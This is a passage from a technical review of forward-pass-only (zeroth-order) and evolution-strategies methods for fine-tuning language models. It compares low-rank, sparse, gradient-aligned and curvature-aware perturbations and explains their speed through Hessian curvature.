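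A valley like the one in the first section, but much narrower, explains this. Take L = ½(1000x² + y²) at the point (0.01, 0.5). The gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly across the valley, but 71% of the loss comes from the y direction, along the valley. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the parameters up the steep sides, and the gradient mostly points back to the floor. The steep part of the update counteracts this noise, while the small remainder makes the lasting progress. When Song and colleagues removed the noise by switching to the full training set at a small learning rate, the gradient quickly stopped aligning with the steep directions. Adding artificial noise or using smaller batches strengthened the alignment.

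Later papers support this division. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the steep part of the update mainly affected the stability of training, while scaling the rest affected its speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines train separately and periodically average their models. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which each part lowers the loss, to reconcile the two results.

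Random-direction updates contain far more noise than batch gradients, so runs that use them probably spend much of their effort on repairs too. In the narrow valley, the trace formula gives a one-step slowdown of 3 at (0.01, 0.5), where the curvature along the gradient is about 1,000, and 1,003 on the valley floor at (0, 0.5), where that curvature is 1. The first figure describes repairs, while the second compares the method with an ideal gradient step that ordinary training could not safely take. Over a whole run at normal learning rates, the steep sides also limit gradient descent's step size, so a fairer estimate of the slowdown is about 2 plus the effective rank, which is again 3 here.

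The slowdown relative to Adam could be larger. On SST-2, Song and colleagues measured Adam's effective learning rate, meaning how far it moves per unit of gradient. With momentum and a nominal learning rate of 0.001, the effective rate was about 2.7 outside the steep space and 0.0004 inside it. A random-direction estimate gives almost no information about individual parameters, so applying Adam to it does not reproduce this advantage, as Dbouk and colleagues found.

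The dispute is consistent with the intrinsic-dimension results. A random subspace has a small component along every direction, so training in it can make progress along the flat directions, while training only in the steep directions cannot. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), a small network trained well in some fixed subspaces of about 300 to 1,000 dimensions but made no progress in others, so which directions a subspace contains matters more than how many dimensions it has.

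### Training from scratch

An untrained network has as many parameters as a pretrained one, so a slowdown proportional to the parameter count d would be the same for both. If curvature sets the speed, pretraining could make a large difference. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of language tasks falls during pretraining, but that shows only that solutions become easier to find in random subspaces, not that random-direction methods converge faster.

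Efforts to train networks from scratch without backpropagation have mostly used small architectures such as convolutional networks, according to *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026). Of the ten recent papers it tabulates, eight cover fine-tuning and four cover training from scratch. According to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), the variance of the gradient estimates makes many such methods impractical for training from scratch. Evolution strategies did train networks from scratch for simulated robots and Atari games, but those networks were tiny compared with language models.

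The best-known success is DeepZero, which Aochuan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Cao, Ma and Tian (2026), in *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks*, credit it with the first training of ImageNet-scale models from scratch by zeroth-order methods. However, DeepZero probes parameters one at a time rather than in random directions. It also skips many parameters by pruning the network, and reuses intermediate results to reduce the computation per probe.

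Cao and colleagues also avoid random directions in parameter space. Their method changes the activity of one unit at a time in a middle layer, measures the effect on the output, and uses that effect to calculate how the layer should change. It then splits each half of the network in the same way until it reaches single layers, where ordinary derivatives give the weight updates. For 16 layers of 100 units, probing every weight takes on the order of M²L² = 2.6 million single-layer evaluations, where M is the width and L the depth. The new method takes on the order of ML log₂ L = 6,400. It needs fewer evaluations because it uses the network's known structure, so the result is weak evidence about how many evaluations random directions need.

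These results fit the idea that pretraining lowers the slowdown, but they do not establish it. Even with exact gradients, training from scratch takes many more steps. If gradient descent needs 100,000 steps, a 30-fold slowdown means 3 million. Liu and colleagues argue that random-direction methods are underexplored rather than too weak, and recommend a control that uses the exact slope along each random direction. If the control succeeds where finite differences fail, the task is not the obstacle. If both fail, the random directions may be the problem.

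Meterez and colleagues found one reason the slowdown could be worse in pretraining. At the end of their runs, they measured how the remaining reducible loss was spread over the directions of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. In the Gauss-Newton tail, the loss in the i-th direction fell only as 1/i^0.1 to 1/i^0.2. If it fell as 1/i^0.15 across the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would hold about 2% of the remaining loss, and training would have to make progress in a huge number of flat directions. A simple fine-tuning task may depend on far fewer directions.

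### What low curvature predicts

If a small trace explains MeZO's speed, several things should follow:

- **Model size should not matter by itself.** Models with the same effective rank should have about the same slowdown, whatever their number of parameters. The largest safe learning rate should be about one over the trace, not one over d times the largest curvature.
- **More directions per step should help up to a point.** Averaging n directions should divide the number of steps by almost n until n approaches tr H/h, and by little more after that. If this ratio is 30, a step with 30 directions should make about half as much progress as a gradient step. The total number of forward passes should not fall.
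- **Perturbing fewer parameters should not help if they are chosen at random.** A random tenth of the parameters holds on average a tenth of the trace and a tenth of the squared gradient. The best learning rate is then ten times larger, but the drop in loss stays about the same. Park and colleagues prove the statement about the trace for random projections in general, including sparse and low-rank ones. A gain requires parameters with a larger share of the squared gradient than of the trace.
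- **Pretraining should matter.** The same network should have a larger slowdown from random weights, or on a task for which pretraining has not prepared it.
- **The trace should match the speed.** If a run is 30 times slower than gradient descent, the trace should be roughly 30 times the largest eigenvalue, and it should stay that low along the whole path. This is the most direct test, because a model could show the other four patterns for reasons that have nothing to do with curvature.

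## Perturbing fewer directions, 2024 to 2026

If most of each random step is wasted, an obvious remedy is to perturb fewer directions. Since 2024, researchers have restricted the perturbations to low-rank matrices, to some of the parameters, or to directions that seem likely to contain the gradient. Many of their papers start from the classical theory that the estimate's noise grows with the number of perturbed parameters, so their results also test whether that number matters.

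### When a smaller set of directions helps

Perturbing only a subset S of the parameters reduces the noise, but the step then misses the part of the gradient outside S. By the trace formula, the best step lowers a quadratic loss on average by

|g_S|² / (2(tr H_S + 2h_S))

where g_S is the part of the gradient in S, H_S is the Hessian restricted to S, and h_S is the curvature along g_S. When the h_S term is small, this gives the condition for a gain from the previous section, a larger share of the squared gradient than of the trace.

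Suppose a loss has 1,000 parameters. The squared gradient is 9 for each of 100 "strong" parameters and 1/9 for each of the other 900, so the strong ones account for 90% of the total. In one version of the loss, every parameter has curvature 1, while in the other, the strong parameters have curvature 9 and the rest have 1/9. The trace of the Hessian is 1,000 in both. The table shows the average drop in loss from the best single step.

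| Perturbed parameters | Equal curvature | Curvature concentrated in the strong parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A typical random 100 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| The 100 strong ones | 4.4 | 0.49 |

Perturbing a random subset of the parameters gains nothing in either version, even with equal curvature, where the classical factor of d applies in full, so we can't tell from this whether d matters. Well-chosen subsets are more informative. If speed depended only on the number of perturbed parameters, perturbing a thousandth of them that held a tenth of the squared gradient would train about 100 times faster than perturbing all of them. If curvature is concentrated in the same parameters as the gradient, the gain could be close to zero.

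Park and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on the average squared gradient after T steps. Apart from terms that also appear for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it is of order

r²/(ρT) + k²/(dT)

Here k is the number of perturbed dimensions and r is a limit on the effective rank. The alignment ρ is the total curvature inside the subspace divided by the largest eigenvalue. For a random subspace, ρ averages k/d times the effective rank, so the first term shrinks as k grows while the second grows. With d = 13 billion and an effective rank of 30, the sum is smallest at about 14 million dimensions, about a thousandth of the parameters. The bound leaves out constants, so the calculation shows only how the best subspace size scales.

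The alignment ρ measures overlap with the curvature but not with the gradient. A high ρ also lowers the largest learning rate the theorem allows, which is roughly proportional to 1/ρ. In a simulation with a 256-parameter quadratic loss, Park and colleagues found that the number of steps fell in proportion to 1/ρ as ρ rose. When optimization of a quadratic loss starts at a random point, the gradient is largest in the steep directions, so a subspace with more curvature also has more of the gradient. In the networks that Song and colleagues trained, however, lasting progress came from outside the steep directions, so a high ρ could be a disadvantage.

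### Low-rank perturbations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (2024) that the gradient of a language model's weight matrix has only a few large singular values during fine-tuning, whereas MeZO's random matrices have nearly full rank. Their method, LOZO, perturbs each weight matrix by a product UVᵀ, where U and V have 2, 4 or 8 columns of normally distributed numbers. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and two columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. LOZO draws a new U at every step but keeps V for 50 or 100 steps, so during that time such a matrix moves within only 4,096 dimensions.

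Having low rank does not make a random matrix point towards the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the effect exactly for a loss that is linear over the width of the probe. For a p × q weight matrix and n perturbations of rank r, the mean squared error of the estimate is

[pq + 1 + 2(p + q + 1)/r] · |g|²/n

With dense perturbations, the bracketed term is pq + 1. Low-rank perturbations therefore add noise, but for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix even rank 1 adds only 0.098%.

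Keeping V fixed reduces the noise, but a random V with two columns captures on average only 2/2,048 of the squared gradient norm. The convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't show a reduction in the number of steps either. In long, noisy runs, its bound on that number is larger than the classical one by a factor of q/r, which is 1,024 in this example.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues' SubZero method, described in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces*, uses perturbations of the form UZVᵀ. U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length 1 and are typically redrawn every 500 to 2,000 steps, while Z is an r × r matrix of random numbers redrawn at every step. On a quadratic loss, the average squared length of the estimate is k + 2 times that of the projected gradient, where k is the number of dimensions in the subspace. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices and r = 64, k is 1,024 times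 smaller than d, but the average squared length of the projected gradient is also 1,024 times smaller than that of the full gradient. The two effects cancel, and the paper's theorem still gives a number of steps proportional to d.

SubZero's gradient estimates have a smaller angle error than MeZO's, but each method's error is measured against the average of its own estimates. For SubZero, that average is the projected gradient, which omits the part of the gradient outside the subspace.

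Staying in one subspace for too long lowers performance. With r = 128, SubZero scored 74.0 when it redrew U and V every 1,000 steps and 68.6 when it kept them fixed for all 20,000.

### Sparse and block-wise perturbations

In 2024, Yong Liu and colleagues introduced Sparse MeZO, which uses a mask to perturb only some of the weights. That year, Wentao Guo and colleagues fine-tuned 0.1% of a model's parameters, which they selected for their sensitivity during pretraining. They reported that this worked better than random-direction training of all the parameters.

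Park and colleagues' theory predicted similar progress per step from random low-rank, sparse and block-wise perturbations, so they chose block-wise perturbation for its speed on real hardware. Their method, MeZO-BCD, perturbs one block of the model at a time, typically one transformer layer, and visits the blocks in a shuffled order. A MeZO step reads or writes every parameter five times, in two forward passes, two perturbations and one update. With N equal blocks, MeZO-BCD reduces the average to 2 + 3/N.

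On OPT-13B, this cut the time per step from 1.04 seconds to 0.375, making it 2.77 times as fast. LOZO took 0.966 seconds and Park and colleagues' version of Sparse MeZO took 1.60. On OPT-1.3B, the training loss fell by about as much per step as with MeZO, as expected from the calculation for random subsets. The time saving comes entirely from moving less data in memory.

### Scores on the same eleven tasks

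Several of these papers repeat the OPT-13B experiments of Malladi and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives the average over the eleven tasks for methods that tune all the parameters. Park and colleagues took their baselines from Chen and colleagues, so MeZO-BCD appears in the same column as LOZO. HiZOO estimates the curvature for each parameter with an extra forward pass and adjusts the steps accordingly.

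| Method | Chen and colleagues' comparison | Yu and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| LOZO (low-rank) | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| SubZero (low-rank) | – | 71.7 |
| MeZO-BCD (one block) | 70.9 | – |
| Sparse MeZO | – | 70.1 |
| HiZOO | – | 68.9 |
| Backpropagation | 72.5 | 76.6 |

LOZO leads MeZO by 1.9 points in its own paper but by only 0.1 in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Most of the difference comes from MeZO's average score, which was 69.4 in the original experiments and varies by 1.7 points between papers. That variation is about as large as the new methods' gains over MeZO. Sparse MeZO is better than MeZO on some tasks, such as RTE (76.9 against 71.5), but much worse on ReCoRD (71.2 against 82.0). Park and colleagues could not fully reproduce Sparse MeZO's published results.

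A gain of several points can come from only a few test questions. SubZero's largest reported improvement when tuning all parameters is 7.1 points, for LLaMA2-7B on CB. The scores on this task are consistent with a 56-question test, where 7.1 points would be four more correct answers.

The benefit to training speed is somewhat larger. Chen and colleagues report that, with OPT-66B on WIC, LOZO reached the same training loss as MeZO in half as many passes through the data. They do not explain why a random subspace should do so well. The learning rate is one possible reason, because it strongly affects MeZO's speed.

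### Directions that follow the gradient

To beat the random subsets, a method has to find out where the gradient is without computing it. Mi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fast LLM Fine-Tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations*, do this with extra probes. Their method, P-GAP, works as follows:

1. Every so often, average several random-direction estimates to get a rough gradient for each weight matrix.
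2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main row and column directions of this rough gradient.
3. For the next steps, perturb the matrix only within the small subspace that these directions span.
4. Adjust each perturbation so that its component along the rough gradient always has the same size.

The last adjustment has little effect by itself. Fixing the size of the component along the gradient only changes the factor d + 2 to d in the earlier calculation of the estimate's length, so most of any benefit must come from the choice of subspace.

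P-GAP reports the largest savings among these methods. For OPT-2.7B on SQuAD, the table gives the cost of training relative to MeZO:

| Method | Steps | GPU-hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 100% | 100% | 9.4 GB |
| HiZOO | 66.7% | 91.5% | 13.3 GB |
| P-GAP | 15.6% | 27.3% | 11.3 GB |
| Backpropagation | 9.3% | 16.8% | 73.5 GB |

P-GAP took 6.4 times fewer steps than MeZO but only 3.7 times fewer GPU-hours, since each of its steps took 1.75 times as long. GPU-hours are the fairer measure, because steps differ in how much computation they involve. On RoBERTa-large, P-GAP needed 5.25 times fewer steps than MeZO on SST-2 and 3.3 times fewer on SNLI. On OPT-2.7B, its final score was higher than MeZO's on SQuAD (74.9 against 66.8) but about the same on RTE (63.8 against 63.5).

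The rough gradient probably does not explain the saving. The noise in an average of a few random-direction estimates is far larger than the gradient. By a standard result on random matrices, the main directions of a 2,560 × 2,560 gradient, the size in OPT-2.7B, start to stand out from the noise only after about 2,560 probes. Even that assumes the best case, where the whole gradient lies in that one matrix and has rank 1. P-GAP's time per step is too short for so many probes unless it renews its subspace very rarely. With fewer probes, the subspace is close to random.

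The experiments of Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They built SubZero's subspace from random-direction gradient estimates, from the weights, and from the activations, which are the inputs to each layer. Random subspaces performed better every time. With OPT-13B on RTE, they scored 74.0, compared with 67.5 for gradient estimates, 65.3 for weights and 53.1 for activations.

Activations should still be a good guide to which directions to perturb. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of outer products of error vectors and layer inputs, so each of its rows is a combination of those inputs. A forward pass computes the inputs, so they require no extra probes. Yu and colleagues suggested that their version failed because activations depend on the batch size. *ZO-Act* (2026) computes a subspace once from activations, keeps it fixed, and reports consistent gains over other random-direction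 methods on Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B. In its theory, as in Park and colleagues' bound, perturbing only within the subspace reduces noise but adds bias from the part of the gradient outside it.

Other variants differ in how they choose or maintain the directions. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) learns the low-rank subspace during training from differences in the loss. *Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) guides its perturbations with Wanda, a pruning method that scores weights by their size and their inputs. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total change to each weight matrix at a fixed low rank, because many low-rank steps otherwise add up to a high-rank change.

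### Directions that avoid curvature

A method can also improve the ratio of gradient to curvature by perturbing less along steep directions. LOREN, introduced by Seung, Lee and Ko (2026) in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning*, does this by learning one vector a for each weight matrix. Each row of the random perturbation varies as usual in most directions but much less along a. LOREN learns a from the same loss values it uses to update the weights, so it needs no additional forward passes, and storing one vector per matrix takes little memory.

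The tests are useful because every method had six forward passes per step. They also left out prompts, which makes the tasks harder for random-direction methods. The table shows average accuracy on four language tasks.

| Method | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | RoBERTa-large (355 million) |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| LOZO | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| HiZOO | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| MeZO with Adam | 64.6 | 73.6 |
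| LOREN | 65.4 | 70.1 |

Random low-rank perturbations gained less than one point over MeZO at the same number of forward passes. Methods that adapt to the loss gained between 6 and 15 points, though the best on RoBERTa-large was Adam, which still perturbs every parameter equally. Part of the gap may be due to poor MeZO runs. MeZO's 54.8% on SST-2 is close to chance for two classes. Dbouk and colleagues also found no advantage for Adam after tuning MeZO's learning rate, although they tested different models and trained LoRA updates.

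### What the gains imply about dimension

With the same number of forward passes, random subspaces raise accuracy by zero to two points and at best cut training time by about half. For directions that follow the gradient or avoid curvature, the best reported saving is a factor of about four to six. These gains are much smaller than the reduction in perturbed dimensions, which is often a thousandfold or more.

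The results are hard to reconcile with a speed that depends on the raw number of parameters, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Random subspaces would give no speed-up under either theory, and some of the supposedly aligned subspaces may be almost random. A decisive experiment would measure each subspace's share of the squared gradient and its share of the trace, and check whether the ratio of the two predicts the speed-up.

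More direct evidence comes from the P-GAP measurements on SQuAD, where backpropagation needed 9.3% as many steps as MeZO. MeZO was therefore only about 11 times slower in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and even perfectly chosen directions could hardly reduce its step count by more than that factor.

### Low-rank perturbations in evolution strategies

The main advantage of low-rank perturbations in evolution strategies (ES) is faster computation. Testing many perturbed copies of a model normally requires generating and reading a full set of weights for each copy. EGGROLL, which Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025, perturbs each weight matrix W by a product ABᵀ, often of rank 1. A layer can then compute Wx once and add a small correction A(Bᵀx) for each copy, so a GPU can evaluate many copies together at nearly the speed of ordinary inference.

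Kaya and Hashemi asked whether such low-rank perturbations distort the update. On a quadratic loss, the average update is exactly the gradient at any rank. On other losses it can be wrong, and they constructed a function on which rank-1 updates move away from the maximum. But in two small blocks of a language model, the average update had a cosine similarity of 0.980 to 0.984 with the backpropagation gradient at every rank they tried. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 made each step 12% to 25% slower and did not reliably improve reward.

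They also halved the noise. EGGROLL scores each perturbation together with its mirror image. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, scores it only once and subtracts the average score of the other copies, so it can test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations. This cut the mean squared error of the estimate by 49% to 50%. With the learning rate unchanged, it made almost no difference to the results:

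| Model and task | Same evaluations, half the error | Same time, more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | −1.1 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

The figures are LOO-ROLL's gains over EGGROLL in percentage points. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. Using the saved evaluations to take more steps helped a great deal. On the 14-billion-parameter model, LOO-ROLL made about 523 updates in the time EGGROLL took to make 200.

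In the trace formula, noise slows training only through curvature. If halving the error changes nothing, the curvature term must have been small at this learning rate, and the steps were probably shorter than necessary. Kaya and Hashemi did not tune the learning rate separately for LOO-ROLL. Extra directions might have helped with a higher learning rate.

### The argument that full-parameter search must fail

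Gu, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Hyper-ES* (2026) that applying evolution strategies directly to billions of parameters is ineffective and unstable. They prove that, as the number of parameters grows, even the best of a limited set of random directions becomes nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 30 directions and 7 billion parameters, the largest cosine is typically about 0.00003. They also show that the useless parts of successive updates add up like a random walk and carry the model away from its pretrained weights.

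Both statements are correct, but neither mentions curvature. They also hold for a loss that is flat in almost every direction, where the drift would be harmless. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that evolution strategies improve language models while moving them about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful direction.

The baseline in the experiments is CMA-ES applied to the weights of a LoRA update. The experiments do not test evolution strategies on all parameters. CMA-ES tries to learn the shape of the best perturbations, which Gu and colleagues note works only if the population is large enough for the number of dimensions. Even so, the baseline raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B on four sets of arithmetic problems from 70.7 to 72.0. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, reached 73.5. CMA-ES improved the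 score modestly even though its update moved the weights about 240 times as far as GRPO's.

Hyper-ES first uses backpropagation to find good directions. It runs seven GRPO steps on each of ten subsets of the training data, which gives ten directions per layer group. CMA-ES then searches for the best combination of them, adjusting 960 numbers for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. That model scored 57.1 on average, compared with 56.2 for GRPO alone. Over three repeated runs the gap was smaller, 56.6 against 56.0.

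Replacing the GRPO directions with random ones lowered the score from 57.1 to 47.6, close to that of the untrained model. Both searches had the same number of dimensions, so the drop came from the choice of directions. Gu and colleagues also derive the condition for a subspace to help. If c is the cosine between the gradient and its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, a random direction in the subspace typically has an alignment of c/√k with the gradient, compared with 1/√d for a random direction in the full space. The subspace therefore helps only if c² exceeds k/d, the share of the gradient's squared norm that a random k-dimensional subspace would hold on average. Hyper-ES meets this condition by computing gradients, so its success does not show that a method limited to forward passes could find such a subspace.

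## Evolution strategies with about thirty perturbations per step, 2025 to 2026

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026; first version September 2025) reports large gains from using evolution strategies (ES) to train all the weights of large language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The main experiments used a population of only 30, which would be too small if the speed of ES depended on the number of parameters. Other researchers have since worked out what such small populations do to a model, and they disagree about how small a population can be.

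### One training step

Each step follows the scheme of Salimans and colleagues, but with only 30 random directions zᵢ. The program scores the 30 perturbed copies θ + εzᵢ on the same set of problems and stores only the seeds of the directions, as MeZO does. It then standardises the 30 average rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives each direction a weight wᵢ. Finally, it moves the parameters by (α/n) Σ wᵢzᵢ, where α is the step size and n is the population size.

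Qiu and colleagues used ε = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. They left out most refinements, including the mirrored perturbations and reward ranks that Salimans and colleagues used. Each copy always picks the most likely next token, so its reward does not depend on chance.

The method scores each copy only once, but it avoids the main weakness of one-evaluation estimates because all 30 copies answer the same problems, so subtracting the mean reward removes what their rewards have in common. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found no benefit from also scoring the mirror images in a test on GSM8K maths problems. This is probably because the model writes its answers token by token, and two copies soon write different texts. Their rewards therefore have less in common than two losses on the same fixed text.

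Earlier implementations of evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, according to Qiu and colleagues. A population of 10,000 provides one direction for every 300 parameters in a network with 3 million, while a population of 30 provides one for about every 230 million in a model with 7 billion.

The contrast is real, but the networks of 2017 started from random weights, and pretraining may reduce the curvature that makes random steps inefficient. The number of directions per step is also only part of the computation. A run of 500 steps with 30 perturbed copies per step scores 15,000 copies, while MeZO's 20,000 steps evaluate the loss at 40,000 perturbed points. In terms of total evaluations, a population of 30 is no more surprising than MeZO's single direction per step.

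### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems, tested on 2,000 others, and allowed each method 3 million answers in total. They compared evolution strategies with three reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation: GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and the older PPO. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best reinforcement learning result from two groups of implementations.

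| Model | Before training | Best of three simple implementations | Best of two VERL implementations | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
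| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies scored higher than reinforcement learning on every model, with the same settings throughout, but the lead depends heavily on the reinforcement learning implementation. On the smallest model, switching to VERL, an open-source training library, raised reinforcement learning's score from 0.5% to 13.5% and cut the lead from 13.9 points to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues list the settings they tried for the simple implementations but describe the VERL runs as using default settings, so the VERL results might improve with tuning.

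Qiu and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and compared it with three published models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 53.0%, the published models 78.0% to 80.6%, and three checkpoints from evolution strategies 76.6% to 80.6%. The comparison somewhat favours evolution strategies, because they had no validation set and chose their checkpoints by benchmark scores.

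A comparison with matched computation is less favourable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* trained three models on GSM8K with 32 perturbations per step for evolution strategies and eight sampled answers per problem for GRPO, which takes about the same number of arithmetic operations. Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, was:

| Model | Before training | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
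|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 91.0 | 92.3 |

On the two smaller models, evolution strategies gained 37% and 56% as much as GRPO. On the largest, they lowered the score. Evolution strategies did better when the model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. Averaged over six tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on this measure rose from 78.6 to 80.4 with evolution strategies and fell to 77.0 with GRPO. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which compares models trained by evolution strategies with strong reinforcement learning checkpoints on maths benchmarks, reports the same pattern.

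GRPO's gradient estimates are also noisy because they depend on which answers the model samples, so none of these experiments measures a slowdown against exact gradients. But if the number of parameters determined the speed, evolution strategies would be millions of times slower, and even the least favourable of these results shows a far smaller gap.

### The curvature hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues suggested that low intrinsic dimension might explain why small populations were enough, but did not test the idea. Some of the same researchers developed it in a paper on curvature, *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026). They propose that a small number of steep directions governs improvement in fine-tuning, and that this number does not grow in proportion to the model's size.

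Their main experiment involved no training. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they made 240 randomly perturbed copies and calculated how much, on average, the best of N copies improved on the original. On GSM8K and two other tasks, the improvement rose quickly with N and levelled off when N was about 30 to 40 for every model size.

The levelling-off is weak evidence about curvature, because the best of N random draws generally levels off as N grows, as Liang and colleagues note. If the changes in reward follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 copies is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the average. This distance rises to 2.04 for the best of 30 and 2.16 for the best of 40. Going from 10 copies to 30 therefore increases it by a third, and going from 30 to 40 increases it by only 6%.

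It is also unsurprising that improving directions stay common as models grow. On the equally curved bowl, where the full slowdown of d + 2 applies, almost half of all sufficiently small random steps lower the loss in any dimension, but each lowers it very little. The experiment does show that, even at 7 billion parameters, a perturbation of width 0.0003 raises the loss through curvature by less than the luckiest copies gain. This puts only a loose upper limit on the total curvature.

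Liang and colleagues also found that when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 GSM8K problems, the reward rose, peaked, and then fell, although all the settings stayed the same. This happened with evolution strategies at populations of 10, 20 and 30, and also with GRPO. Since they measured the reward on the training problems, overfitting cannot explain the fall.

The pattern also appeared in training on a quadratic function of 128 parameters, 16 with curvature 1 and the rest with curvature 0.05. Training quickly finds the best values for the steep parameters. Meanwhile, random movement builds up along the gentle ones and eventually worsens the result by more than further progress on the steep ones improves it. Larger populations reduce the damage.

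In a short run, the damage from noise depends on the total curvature, but in a very long run it depends on how many directions have any curvature at all. If every step adds noise of the same size, each curved direction eventually settles at the same average loss, because noise moves the parameters further in directions with less curvature. At learning rate α, a direction with curvature λ takes on the order of 1/(αλ) steps to settle. Decay after a few hundred steps suggests that the low-curvature directions are not perfectly flat.

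Liang and colleagues say they did not measure Hessian spectra, so their evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Even if the loss has a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones, as they suggest, the Hessian's trace could still be large, because billions of tiny eigenvalues can have a large sum.

### A model that improves while all its copies are worse

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* shows that evolution strategies can keep improving a model even when almost none of its perturbed copies score higher than it does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 500 steps on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using the settings of Qiu and colleagues, and scored the unperturbed parent model at every step. At first, many of the 30 copies beat the parent. Partway through training, the share of better copies fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving.

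The same thing happened with another 7-billion-parameter model and with a 60,000-parameter image network that started from random weights. The effect was strongest when every copy answered the same large set of problems, which makes lucky scores less likely.

To find out why the copies were worse, the researchers took checkpoints from the two runs and perturbed each one 300 times at several widths. Before training, wider perturbations spread the rewards but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps, wider perturbations clearly lowered the average, and after 500 steps they lowered it more. On Sudoku, copies perturbed at the training width scored several standard deviations below their parent.

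This experiment comes close to measuring the trace of Q, where Q is minus the Hessian of the reward. On a quadratic function, perturbed copies score ½ε² tr Q lower than their parent on average. The results suggest that the trace is small at the start of fine-tuning and grows as the model learns. Part of the growth may come from the scoring, since perturbations can't lower the score much when the model solves few puzzles.

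Copies that score worse than the parent can still be informative. Directions that scored relatively well at a small perturbation width also tended to do so at a large one, where all the copies were worse than the parent. In high dimensions, random vectors have almost exactly the same length, so most copies lose a similar amount to curvature. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences that come from the gradient.

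### The signal and the noise of an update

The same paper calculates how one update divides into a useful part and a useless part. As in the earlier calculation of the estimate's length, each direction is zᵢ = aᵢu + bᵢ, where u is the unit vector along the gradient of the reward, aᵢ is normal with variance 1, and bᵢ is perpendicular to u and about √(d − 1) long.

Suppose first that the reward is linear over the width of the perturbations. The copies' rewards then differ only through aᵢ. Their standard deviation is ε|g|, so standardising them gives wᵢ = aᵢ, and the update is

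(α/n) Σ aᵢ(aᵢu + bᵢ)

Along the gradient, it averages (α/n) Σ aᵢ² = α. This is the signal, and it does not depend on n. At right angles to the gradient, the update adds n independent vectors, which partly cancel. The typical length of this noise is

α√((d − 1)/n)

Using more copies therefore reduces an update's sideways movement in proportion to 1/√n, but does not increase its average movement along the gradient. With d = 7 × 10⁹ and n = 30, the model moves √(d/n), or about 15,000, times as far sideways as it does along the gradient.

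The sideways movement costs reward through curvature, as in the trace formula. Its average cost is α² tr Q/(2n), so the expected gain per step is

α|g| − α² tr Q/(2n)

These formulas explain the paradox. The table compares a single copy with the update, for a model with 7 billion parameters and the settings of Qiu and colleagues:

| | One perturbed copy | The update |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the gradient | about 0.001, up or down | 0.0005 up, on average |
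| Movement sideways | 84 | 7.6 |
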